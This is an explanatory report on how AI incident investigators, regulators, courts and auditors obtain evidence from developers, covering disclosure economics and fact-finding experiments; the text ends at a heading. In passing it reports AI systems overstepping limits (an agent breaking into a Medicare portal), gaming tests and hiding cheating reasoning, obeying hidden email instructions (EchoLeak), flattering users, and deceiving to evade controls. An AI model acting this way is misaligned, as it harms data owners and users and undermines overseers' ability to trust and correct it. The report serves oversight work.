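# Evidence-Gathering Powers of AI Incident Investigators and Auditors

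## Who holds the evidence and who can demand it

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice the breach and learned of it from an email OpenAI sent in September, about a month after the company's security team had recorded the incident internally, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

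When an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, somebody has to work out what it did and why. The system's developer usually holds most of the records needed to answer that question, but the people with a duty to ask it usually work for outside institutions. These can loosely be called oversight bodies, and they include regulators, accident boards, prosecutors, parliamentary committees, courts and auditors. Their powers range from only requesting information to entering a developer's premises and reading its files.

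### What the evidence is, and why the developer has it

How much investigators can find out depends first on their level of access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) distinguish three levels in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. An examiner with white-box access has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), its training data and the records of how the company trained it. Grey-box access covers the surroundings in which the model ran, such as logs, prompts and tool calls, but not the model itself. An examiner with black-box access sees only the inputs and outputs. Typically, the company that owns the model has white-box access, a business that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, and a regulator who arrives after the incident has black-box access.

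In one paper's invented example, a financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model, and over several weeks the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs and prompts and replay the parts of the system it controls. The developer can test whether somebody poisoned the fine-tuning data. The regulator sees only the bad advice, so it has to build a stand-in model and reason from how that behaves, which gives a much less certain answer. The paper acknowledges that real access is patchier, since an investigator may get logs without the prompts, or weights without the training data.

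The most useful item is probably the activity log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines this as a record of everything that went into and came out of each component: the user's request, the system prompt (standing instructions the developer puts ahead of every conversation), the web pages the agent read and the commands it sent, with times and identifiers. Agents that work together also leave behind the messages they sent each other. An agent's incident is a series of steps ending in a bad state, so *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues for collecting the whole trace of the run, including message histories, connected systems and execution logs. The trace also shows how much freedom the agent had in practice, which can differ from what its designers intended.

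Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but outsiders often cannot see that text. In one evaluation, it revealed an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. The text is imperfect evidence, because it does not always match whatever produced the action. Ezell and colleagues cite work in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. They also give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories described the flaw, but without records of the model's reasoning, an outsider could not tell whether it had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway.

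Test results and change records from before the incident show what the developer had learned about the system and what it changed between versions. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined badly, a conclusion no one could have reached without the list of changes.

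Internal correspondence shows who in the company knew about a problem and what they did about it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category registers of accepted risks, documented safeguards, design changes made after release, and the routes by which staff could raise concerns or get approval. Even a complete log of an agent's actions could omit an engineer's earlier warning about the problem.

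Investigators may also want to rerun the incident, which requires the same version of the model with the same settings. Developers update models without announcing it, so an outsider who tests the public product a month later may be testing a different version.

The text a model is processing at a given moment, and the activity inside the model, are mostly lost unless someone has arranged to save them. As of 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. An investigator who arrives six weeks after an incident may therefore find no records left to request. The usual remedy is a preservation notice, a formal warning not to delete or alter records that may be needed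 as evidence, but it works only if the sender already knows that something happened.

The developer holds only part of the evidence. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require the businesses that deploy a system to monitor it, keep the logs under their control and report certain incidents. Users know which accounts and permissions they gave an agent, and victims have their own server records. The developer is also not always the first to know about an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Even so, the EU Act requires deployers to notify the provider, its term for the developer, of a serious incident before they notify the authorities. *The Law of Stop* proposes notifying both at the same time.

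### Who does the asking

An accident board investigates why an accident happened in order to prevent a recurrence. The best known is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Under its regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, these investigations are "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties" and are not conducted to assign blame or liability. The NTSB cannot order anyone to fix anything. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each of its recommendations within 90 days but may refuse, with reasons.

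Regulators investigate to decide whether a company they supervise has broken a rule and what to do about it. In the EU, the European Commission and its AI Office do this for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind the big chatbots. Prosecutors, and attorneys general in the US, decide whether to bring a case to court, and they generally need a suspected offence before they start. The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

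Legislatures investigate to write laws and to get answers on the public record. Information Age reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed under questioning by an Australian parliamentary committee that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. An auditor checks a developer's records, systems or claims against a standard and reports the result, and can begin without an accident having happened.

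A civil court belongs on the list, although it does not conduct its own investigation. The plaintiffs gather the evidence because they want compensation or an order against the company, and the judge mostly decides what evidence they may obtain.

### One investigator or two sides

These bodies find facts in two basic ways. In inquisitorial fact-finding, one neutral official or body decides what evidence to seek and gathers it, as when a head teacher finds a broken window, questions the children who were in the yard, checks the camera and then decides what happened. In adversarial fact-finding, opposing parties each gather and present evidence, and a judge or jury decides between them. For example, two drivers who disagree about a dented door each bring photographs and witnesses to small-claims court, and the judge decides from that evidence without going to inspect the car.

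Each method has a weakness. If the head teacher doesn't think to ask the caretaker, nobody else will. If one driver can afford an engineer's report and the other cannot, the judge hears one good account and one poor one.

Most bodies mix inquisitorial and adversarial methods. A prosecutor investigates mostly alone, then has to defend the result against an opponent at trial. The European Commission collects its own evidence, but a company can contest a fine in court. The NTSB lets companies take part in the fact-finding, usually because they know the machine best, and encourages them to submit proposed findings. The process is still inquisitorial because the board alone picks the participants, with no appeal, and works independently of them. A company that joins must sign a form agreeing not to withhold relevant information from the NTSB, and the board can remove it for conduct that harms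 the investigation.

### The powers, by how much they leave to the developer

In a voluntary briefing, the developer decides whether to speak, when, to whom, and which facts to mention. An incomplete account usually has no consequences. Lying to a government agency can be a crime, but selective disclosure, such as reporting three true facts and omitting a fourth, seldom is when there is no duty to disclose. In November 2026, the Australian government accepted a review that asked officials to consider a reporting duty for incidents like the Medicare breach, but the review did not create one, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

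The law sets what triggers an incident report and when it is due, but the developer writes it. Sidhu and colleagues set out the EU Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment, but not near misses. Providers have 2 days to report infrastructure disruption, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents.

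California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, has four triggers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to elicit it, to get round its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

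California gives a developer 15 days to report a qualifying incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident. An agent that got into a stranger's server, read some files and hurt nobody would probably fall outside all four categories in that definition. The developer makes the first judgement about whether an event fits. California can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to report, but the state must first learn from someone else that there was something to report.

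An information request, a regulator's formal demand for documents or answers, lets the regulator choose the questions, but the company still decides which documents answer them. Under the AI Act, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the regulator wants and by when, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. A company's lawyers may send the answer, but the company remains fully responsible for it, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Other EU laws distinguish a simple request, which a company may leave unanswered, from a request by binding decision, where the Commission can also fine a company for not answering. In both cases, the regulator gets answers only to the questions it thought to ask, so a request for "all safety evaluations of the model" may miss a chat thread in which two researchers discussed an odd result.

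A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify, which a court can enforce. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. The side requesting evidence defines the categories, which can be broad, such as every message about a given incident. The company's own people still run the search, so they keep some discretion over what they hand over. An opponent who suspects that evidence is missing can question witnesses under oath about where they looked and ask a judge to order a fuller search. The judge can impose penalties and, where a company has deliberately destroyed records, may let the jury assume that they were unfavourable to the company.

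Inspection powers let investigators search for evidence themselves instead of relying on the company to do it. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies*, NTSB staff may enter the site of an accident and, during reasonable hours, inspect any related record, process or facility. In 2024, Congress also empowered the board to require manufacturers, their suppliers and their parent companies to provide any recorder or recording relevant to the accident, whatever information it needs to read the recording, and enough design data to run its own simulations. The information needed to read a recording matters about as much as the recording itself, because a log full of a company's private codes is of little use without the key. The board alone decides how to conduct the tests and who may watch.

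The nearest European power for AI is narrower because it covers only access to the model. The AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if an information request has not produced enough, or to investigate systemic risk. The Commission may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and fine a company that refuses access, as the European Commission's *Article 92* sets out. Investigators would still have to request emails and meeting notes under Article 91, and the company would do the search itself.

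A standing audit recurs whether or not anything has gone wrong, so the developer cannot wait for an incident before deciding which records to tidy up. The auditor chooses which files to sample and whom to interview. An auditor who cannot get a record can say so in the report or decline to give an opinion, and any further consequences depend on the law behind the audit. This assumes that someone other than the developer set the audit's scope. If the developer picks the auditor, limits what they may see and approves the report, it has nearly as much choice over what to disclose as it would in a voluntary briefing.

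### Two rules that limit the evidence

Legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers, applies against most of the compulsory powers above. It protects the communications but not the underlying facts. Emailing a server log to a lawyer does not make the log privileged, but the lawyer's memo explaining what the log means generally is. A developer that has its lawyers run the internal investigation may therefore hold the best existing account of an incident and be entitled to withhold it.

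A use restriction limits what anyone may later do with material that a developer has given an investigator, for example in a lawsuit. US law keeps the NTSB's reports on an accident out of evidence in suits for damages over that accident. An engineer can then tell the board about a design mistake with less fear of helping plaintiffs, but the injured people who sue have to establish the same mistake themselves through discovery.

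## When a company will reveal evidence against itself

Even under a subpoena, a developer's own staff run the search, so investigators need to know when a company would choose to reveal evidence that damages it. Economists have studied this question since about 1980, mostly using the example of sellers and buyers. They first concluded that, under certain conditions, companies reveal everything even when no law requires it.

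### Why silence can give a company away

Suppose three developers each run the same safety test on an agent and score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator knows the three scores but not which developer got which. It is more lenient with a company when it believes the agent is safer, so every developer wants the regulator's estimate to be high. A developer can publish its score or withhold it, but cannot fake it.

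If all three keep quiet, the regulator's best estimate for each is the average, 0.5. The developer with 0.9 does better by publishing, so it publishes. The regulator's best estimate for the other two then falls to 0.3, so the developer with 0.5 publishes too. That lets the regulator infer that the last silent company scored 0.1. Economists call this unravelling.

Two papers from 1981 made the argument general. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller gives no number, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". The buyer likewise takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Grossman chose a seller with no competitors or repeat customers,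 who has the most to gain from misleading people, and found that even this seller tells the whole truth.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses what to show a decision-maker. One of his examples was a firm facing its regulator.

The argument holds only if the company cannot forge evidence. Grossman assumed that a third party could check any claim for free, such as a claim about the number of oranges in a box. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives an auditor as an example of someone who can make a statement reliable. A developer's claim that its agent "behaves responsibly" is closer to a claim that a product will make the buyer happy, which nobody can check.

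The regulator must also know that the evidence exists. Milgrom noted that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Services Australia could not infer anything from OpenAI's silence about the Medicare portal, because it did not know there had been a breach.

Finally, the regulator has to treat silence with suspicion and act on what it infers. In Milgrom's model, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes the worst that fits what the seller has said. If a regulator gives companies the benefit of the doubt, or a legal rule bars it from drawing conclusions from silence, the chain of disclosure breaks at the first step. Laboratory experiments have tested whether real people are as suspicious as the theory requires.

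A suspicious regulator may still lack the time to review all of a company's evidence. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can review only some of the seller's results, say three out of ten. The seller then reports the best three, and the buyer concludes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those. The buyer can infer this only because it knows there were ten results.

Publishing may also harm a company, for example if test results expose trade secrets or show attackers a weakness. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) set out Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which any disclosure has a fixed cost. If safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and publishing costs 0.1, every company below 0.2 keeps quiet. A company at exactly 0.2 gets 0.1 whether it publishes (its score minus the cost) or keeps quiet (the average score of the silent group).

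Grossman concluded that a law forcing sellers to disclose has no purpose when disclosure is free, but he told readers to view this "with extreme caution" because disclosure usually costs something. He also saw a case for such laws where the buyer has no idea what to ask. Regulators are often in that position after an AI incident, when they do not know which tests the developer ran or what the developer's logs record.

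### When the company may have nothing to show

Companies sometimes have no evidence, because they never ran the test or because they deleted the logs. Milgrom suggested studying the case where a buyer cannot verify how many results a seller has, but left that for others. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studies a version of this problem among company managers. Managers often withhold forecasts that would move the share price, even though releasing them would not hurt the business. Investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who has no forecast.

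The same reasoning applies to a developer. Suppose its safety, v, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability p the developer holds evidence that proves v, and otherwise it has nothing. The regulator knows p but cannot check whether the developer has evidence, and a developer without evidence cannot prove that it has none.

There will be some threshold, v*, below which a company with evidence keeps quiet. The regulator's estimate of a silent company is then an average over two groups. The companies with no evidence make up 1−p of the total and have an average safety of 1/2. The companies hiding something make up p × v* and have an average safety of v*/2. So the estimate is

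[(1−p)/2 + p(v*)²/2] ÷ [(1−p) + p v*].

A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing or keeping quiet, so this estimate has to equal v*. Rearranging gives p(v*)² + 2(1−p)v* − (1−p) = 0, and the positive solution is

v* = √(1−p) / (1 + √(1−p)).

With p = 0.75, the square root of 1 − p is 0.5 and the threshold is one third. Out of 100 companies, 25 have no evidence and average 0.5, and 25 hide bad evidence and average about 0.17. The regulator's estimate for a silent company is therefore one third, equal to the threshold, as required. The regulator overrates the companies hiding bad evidence and, on average, underrates those with none.

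| Chance the company holds evidence (p) | It keeps quiet below (v*) | Silent companies, per 100 | Of those, hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71 | 21 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 | 9 |

Rules that make companies test their systems and keep their logs raise p, which shrinks the range of results that a company can hide. They do this partly by removing innocent explanations for missing evidence. For example, a developer that normally deletes an agent's activity logs after 30 days has an innocent explanation for not having them after six weeks, but it loses that explanation if the law requires it to keep them for two years.

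In the table, the number of companies hiding something rises from 21 to 25 between p = 0.5 and p = 0.75, because more of them have something to hide. It falls only at higher values of p. A weak record-keeping rule that most companies follow loosely could therefore lead to more concealment than no rule, although it would still leave the regulator uninformed about fewer companies overall.

Inconclusive tests have the same effect as missing ones. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers cannot tell whether the seller's silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one.

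Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that managers sometimes respond to independent bad news by releasing information that shows things are less bad than investors feared. This reveals that they had been withholding it. For example, if a victim publishes server logs and the developer responds with a detailed and more flattering timeline, the developer has probably had that timeline for a while.

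### Adding a penalty

Now suppose the law punishes withholding. What matters to the company is the expected penalty, k, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the punishment, measured on the same 0-to-1 scale as the regulator's estimate. Only a company that holds evidence and hides it pays. The company at the threshold now compares v* with the estimate for silent companies minus k, which changes the solution to

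v* = [√(1−p+p²k²) − (1−p) − pk] / p.

Setting k to zero gives the earlier formula. With p = 0.75, an expected penalty of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.33 to 0.24, and a penalty of 0.2 lowers it to 0.16. At a penalty of 0.5, no company hides anything, whatever the value of p. The penalty of 0.1 lowers the threshold by slightly less than 0.1 because silence looks less suspicious when fewer companies hide bad results, which gives companies slightly more reason to stay silent.

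A fine of 0.5 with a one-in-five chance of detection has the same effect here as a fine of 1 with a one-in-ten chance. An oversight body that cannot increase the fine can instead raise the chance of detection by securing records the developer does not control. An expected penalty of 0.1 also does more when combined with good record-keeping. At p = 0.96, it lowers the threshold to about 0.09.

*Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) models companies that compare the cost of complying with a legal duty to disclose with what they would pay if caught breaking it. Franke and Simons (2023) studied a rule that requires disclosure only from companies below a set value, and under which offenders are caught only some of the time. The worst companies disclosed because they had to, the best disclosed voluntarily, and those in the middle stayed silent. An incident-reporting law that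 applies only above a certain level of harm may well leave a similar gap, in which near misses go unreported.

### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

Companies partly choose p, although the analysis so far has taken it as given. If a developer must publish every bad result, it may decide not to look for any. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made an early version of this argument in 1985, about sellers deciding whether to test product quality.

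The threshold example shows how large the effect could be. With p = 0.75 and no duty to disclose, a company without results gets the silent estimate, 1/3. If it tests, a third of the time the result is below 1/3, so it keeps quiet and still gets 1/3. In the other two thirds it publishes and gets 2/3 on average. Its overall average is 5/9, or about 0.56, so testing gains it about 0.22. Under a duty to publish that everyone obeys, only untested companies stay silent, so they get the plain average of 0.5. A company that tests also gets 0.5 on average, because it has to publish bad results along with good ones, so testing gains it nothing on average.

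In practice a developer has other reasons to test, such as fixing the product before it embarrasses the company, so the incentive to test shrinks but doesn't disappear. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that either rule can be better for society, because a duty to disclose makes better use of the information companies already have, while voluntary disclosure leads them to acquire more. This also holds where companies are liable only for negligence. The two rules become equivalent under strict liability, where a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, since consumers then have no need to know the risk. A regulator, however, still wants to know about the risk before the harm happens.

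If a company must run tests as well as disclose the results, it cannot protect itself by staying ignorant, and a refusal to test is much easier to spot than a hidden result. But a developer that wants to find nothing can still choose a test that is short, easy or often inconclusive. A testing rule therefore has to specify the test in some detail or let an outsider run it.

The argument applies more strongly to some kinds of evidence than to others. An agent's activity log is a by-product of running it, so a retention duty only has to stop the company from deleting the log. But a company chooses whether to ask its engineers why an agent misbehaved, and a duty to publish the answer might well discourage it from asking.

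Grossman worried about a different side effect. If buyers can sue over any undisclosed fact and then search the seller's records, sellers will protect themselves by disclosing so much irrelevant information that the disclosures no longer show which products are good. A regulator that receives 40,000 pages has a similar problem.

### Two advocates or one investigator

The models so far have one company facing one decision-maker. Adding an opponent brings back the choice between adversarial and inquisitorial fact-finding. Economists have several arguments for including an opponent, and each depends on different assumptions.

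*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises a 1986 model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which a sophisticated decision-maker understands the parties' motives and draws conclusions from what they conceal, while an unsophisticated one learns only what it is told. Conflicting interests among the parties help the unsophisticated decision-maker most. If a developer shows a trusting regulator three good tests of an agent and leaves out a bad fourth one, the regulator will believe the agent is safe. If an injured customer also has the fourth test, the customer will produce it, and the regulator will see all four without needing to suspect the developer. This assumes that the parties cannot falsify evidence, and that whoever gains from revealing a fact also has it.

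Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears both sides with one who investigates alone. He found that hearing both sides is strictly better, even when the lone arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. The advantage comes from the arbitrator's ability to decide which side carries the burden of proof.

A simplified version with numbers shows how. Suppose the developer is at fault in half of incidents. An innocent developer can prove its innocence 90% of the time. When the developer is at fault, the injured party can prove it 30% of the time. Neither side will produce proof that hurts it. If either side produces proof, the arbitrator decides correctly. If neither does, the arbitrator rules against the developer, because an innocent one would probably have produced proof. That ruling is wrong only when the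 developer is innocent but lacks proof, which happens in 5% of cases. By comparison, an investigator who discovers the truth 60% of the time (the average of 90 and 30) and otherwise guesses is wrong in 20% of cases.

If both parties could prove their case 60% of the time, this simple version would produce a tie. The arbitrator does better because one side is much better informed and the arbitrator can hold that side's silence against it. In an earlier draft, Shin (1996) described the advantage as increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the one before, unlike improvements in the arbitrator's own information.

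*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) bases its case for having two sides on how investigators are paid. In its model, as Beniers and colleagues restate it, a decision-maker hires people to look for reasons to move policy one way or the other. It cannot make their pay depend by contract on the quality of what they find, so it pays them according to the decision. Policy moves if there is evidence on one side only, and the status quo stays if there is evidence on both sides or neither. A single investigator who has found one piece of evidence therefore has a reason to stop looking, because a second piece pointing the other way would cancel the first and make it look as if they had found nothing.

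Suppose searching one side costs 10 and finds something 30% of the time. An investigator who searches only one side moves the decision 30% of the time, and one who searches both moves it 42% of the time. Because the second search adds only 12 percentage points, the decision-maker has to pay about 83 each time the decision moves to make that search worthwhile. That averages 35 for work that costs 20. Two advocates, each paid about 48 when the decision goes their way, do the same work for an average total of 20. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no payment for moving the decision would get a single investigator to search both sides.

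This result assumes investigators are paid by outcome, but most official investigators are salaried. An accident board's staff may also care about their professional reputation, which would suffer if they ignored half the evidence. The concern still seems reasonable for an ambitious prosecutor or a consultant whose next contract depends on reaching a clear finding.

Beniers and colleagues point out that if both advocates search at once and one finds something early, the other can hope only for a draw, and gives up unless draws are also rewarded. They propose letting one side search first and setting the second side's reward after seeing what the first has found. This either takes longer or loses some of the evidence.

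Unlike models that favour opposing parties, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) finds that neither an adversarial court nor a neutral investigator is always more accurate. The court weighs the most favourable item from each side, while the investigator averages all the evidence. The parties are better informed, but the investigator is unbiased.

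### When one side holds nearly all the evidence

In a typical AI incident, the developer's opponent, if it has one, can point only to a bad outcome and perhaps its own server records. The Milgrom and Roberts mechanism mostly fails here because an opponent cannot produce a fourth test it has never heard of, so a trusting regulator is no better informed. More opponents do not help if they all know equally little.

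The arithmetic behind Dewatripont and Tirole's result also changes. Suppose the developer's advocate still finds evidence 30% of the time, but the outsider finds it only 2% of the time because it doesn't have the files. The reward needed to make the outsider's search worthwhile rises from about 48 to over 700. Lawyers will therefore take cases with very large damages, or ones that resemble many others, and turn down small ones. Discovery addresses the cause of this problem by raising the outsider's chance of finding evidence.

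The burden-of-proof argument is stronger than one might expect. Suppose, changing the earlier example, that an innocent developer can prove its case 95% of the time and the injured party can do so only 5% of the time. An arbitrator who can hold silence against the developer is then wrong in only 2.5% of cases. If the injured party has to prove its case, as plaintiffs usually do in civil suits, the arbitrator is wrong in 47.5% of cases, barely better than a coin toss. When the evidence is this lopsided, who has to prove the case matters far more than how many sides there are. A neutral investigator who can enter the premises and find the truth 95% of the time does exactly as well as an arbitrator who can hold silence against the developer.

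These numbers overstate how well the arbitrator does, because they treat proof as all or nothing. In practice, a company can hand over some pieces of evidence and withhold others. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models this. In the model, a party that searches successfully always finds one suggestive piece of evidence, and sometimes also a second piece that settles the matter. If it submits only the first, the court cannot tell whether it also found the second. A regulator that receives an incident timeline without the internal chat is in much the same position.

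Their model also covers an opponent who has no access to the evidence but can question the side that does. Questioning alone leaves the court wrong as often as before, because it sometimes exposes a party that held something back and sometimes makes an honest one look dishonest. The errors favour the questioner more often, however, so the party being questioned expects to win less often and gathers less evidence. If its own lawyer can then question it again to repair the damage, the court makes fewer mistakes with the evidence it has. The party still has less reason to gather evidence, so the net effect depends on how much it would otherwise have gathered. For an AI developer, this weaker incentive should matter less for logs, which exist anyway, than for optional tests.

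An opponent's effect on a company's disclosure can also depend on the penalty for concealment. In the models in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), informed parties can encourage one another to reveal more when concealment is penalized. When disclosure itself is burdensome, each tends to leave it to the others, and the decision-maker can end up worse off with an extra source. A developer that expects a victim to publish the story anyway may therefore withhold its own records, unless the penalty for hiding them outweighs the burden of disclosing them.

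## Laboratory tests of advocates against neutral investigators

Economists assume in their models that advocates look for evidence out of self-interest and that decision-makers draw shrewd inferences from silence. Since the early 1970s, researchers have occasionally tested both assumptions by having students play lawyers, judges and sellers. When Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on how adversarial and inquisitorial procedures affect deterrence and settlement, they could name only four earlier works that compared the two kinds of fact-finding in the laboratory.

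### Buying facts with points

Lawyers often defend adversarial trials by claiming that two partisans will find more evidence than neutral investigators would. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this claim on 104 first-year law students, who acted as attorneys in an invented criminal case. In the case, two friends who gamble together, Adams and Zemp, meet in a tavern. Zemp knocks Adams to the floor and throws something at him, and Adams stabs Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue is whether Adams acted in self-defence.

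Each student sat in a cubicle and used points to buy facts about the case from the experimenter. They had five chances to buy and could take as many facts as they liked each time. The price rose with every purchase, to imitate how a real lawyer finds the easiest evidence first and has to work harder for the rest. The students believed that leftover points would increase their pay. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

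Half the students were advocates, told to advance one man's interests, and part of their pay depended on the verdict. The other half were neutral investigators, told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and their pay did not depend on the result. Each student also learned whether the attorney on the other side was an advocate or neutral. The researchers fixed the supply of facts so that 25%, 50% or 75% of what a student bought favoured that student's side.

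The table gives the average number of facts each student bought, combining students who faced an advocate with those who faced a neutral attorney.

| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Advocates | Neutral investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. Advocates searched harder when the early facts went against them, and otherwise they did no more than the neutral students. Across all three conditions, the two groups bought almost the same number of facts, 21.7 and 22.0.

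Lind and colleagues explain this by what each group needed the facts for. A neutral investigator can stop once they feel sure what happened. An advocate whose case already looks good can stop too, but one who is losing has to keep buying to find more favourable facts. When two advocates opposed each other in the lopsided case, the one with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average and the one with the stronger case bought 17.0. Their total of 44.5 was only slightly more than the 42.5 bought by two neutral students, so the contest mostly shifted effort to the weaker side.

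The judge did not get more facts from advocates than from neutral investigators. In the lopsided case, pairs of advocates passed on about 18 different facts and neutral pairs about 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What the advocates left out

The advocates withheld nearly everything that hurt their side. Lind and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means a student passed on the same mix of facts they had found, and 1 means they slanted it as far as they could. Groups of advocates averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, and neutral students stayed between 0.01 and 0.15.

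When two advocates opposed each other and the evidence was balanced, their biases cancelled out and the judge received a balanced set of facts. When the evidence was 25 to 75 against one party, the judge received a mix of about 36 to 64, because the advocate with the weaker case had bought extra facts and given the judge the ones that helped their side. Two neutral students gave the judge facts in the same 25 to 75 ratio they had found.

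Lind and colleagues see this as a possible safeguard, because early evidence can be unrepresentative by chance and the losing side's extra work corrects for that. But if the early evidence was representative, the extra work makes a strong case look weaker to the judge than it is.

Of the pairings tested, an advocate facing a neutral attorney is most like an ordinary regulatory investigation, where a developer's lawyers argue for the developer and the official argues for nobody. In the experiment, this pairing raised the share of evidence favouring the advocate's client from 50% to 60%, from 25% to about 33%, and from 75% to 88%. The advocate sent every favourable fact, while the neutral student sent some of each kind, so nobody made up for what the advocate had left out. An official who also makes the decision can discount what a company's lawyers send, which the students could not do. Even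 so, the result is a reason to worry about a neutral official who relies on the company for part of the file.

Lind and colleagues were surprised to find that advocates passed on slightly more unfavourable facts when they faced another advocate than when they faced a neutral attorney. They suspect that the contest made students misread bad facts as good ones, and they found that students who overestimated the strength of their case also slanted their presentations less. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, similarly argues that playing an adversarial role pulls people's view of the evidence towards that role. If so, a company lawyer sorting through chat messages after an incident may honestly fail to see that one of them is damaging.

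Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review* (1977), offer a tactical explanation instead. Defence lawyers often ask their own client about a criminal record before the prosecutor can, because a jury reacts less harshly to a damaging fact when the side it hurts reveals it. On this account, a company volunteers a damaging fact when it expects an opponent to reveal it anyway.

### Judges who already suspect the answer

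The 1973 experiment ended when the facts reached the judge. The same three researchers had examined judges a year earlier, in a Harvard Law Review study that Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* describes and criticises at length. College students acted as judges in a case about another tavern brawl. The researchers led half of them to expect a guilty defendant by first reading them a series of cases in which most similar conduct had been unlawful.

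All the judges then heard fifty short statements of fact, half favouring the defendant and half damaging to him. In the inquisitorial version, one person read out all fifty. In the adversarial version, a student at a table marked "prosecution" read the damaging ones and a student at a table marked "defense" read the favourable ones.

Among judges with no prior expectation, the number of presenters made no significant difference. Judges who expected guilt convicted more often when a single person read everything. The gap was widest partway through, when judges in the single-presenter version had heard only the damaging facts. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what an advocate says because they expect it to be slanted, but are less wary of someone they take to be neutral.

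Damaska accepts the numbers but doubts that the experiment tested fact-finding at all. The judges had no reason to question the statements they heard, so in his view the experiment resembles closing arguments more than the presentation of evidence. The researchers also didn't know whether the defendant was guilty, so the judges who stuck with their expectation of guilt may have been correct. A version in which the researchers knew the answer would have met this objection.

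He also points out that the inquisitorial judge in the experiment only listened. In a continental European trial, the judge reads a file on the case and then questions the witnesses. A judge who has read the file tends to form an early theory, ask questions that fit it and be more receptive to answers that confirm it. An accident investigator could make the same mistake, for example by deciding on the first day that an attacker had tampered with an agent and then looking mainly for signs of tampering. The 1972 study could not measure the strength of this effect because its judges asked no questions.

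### Getting a secret out of one side

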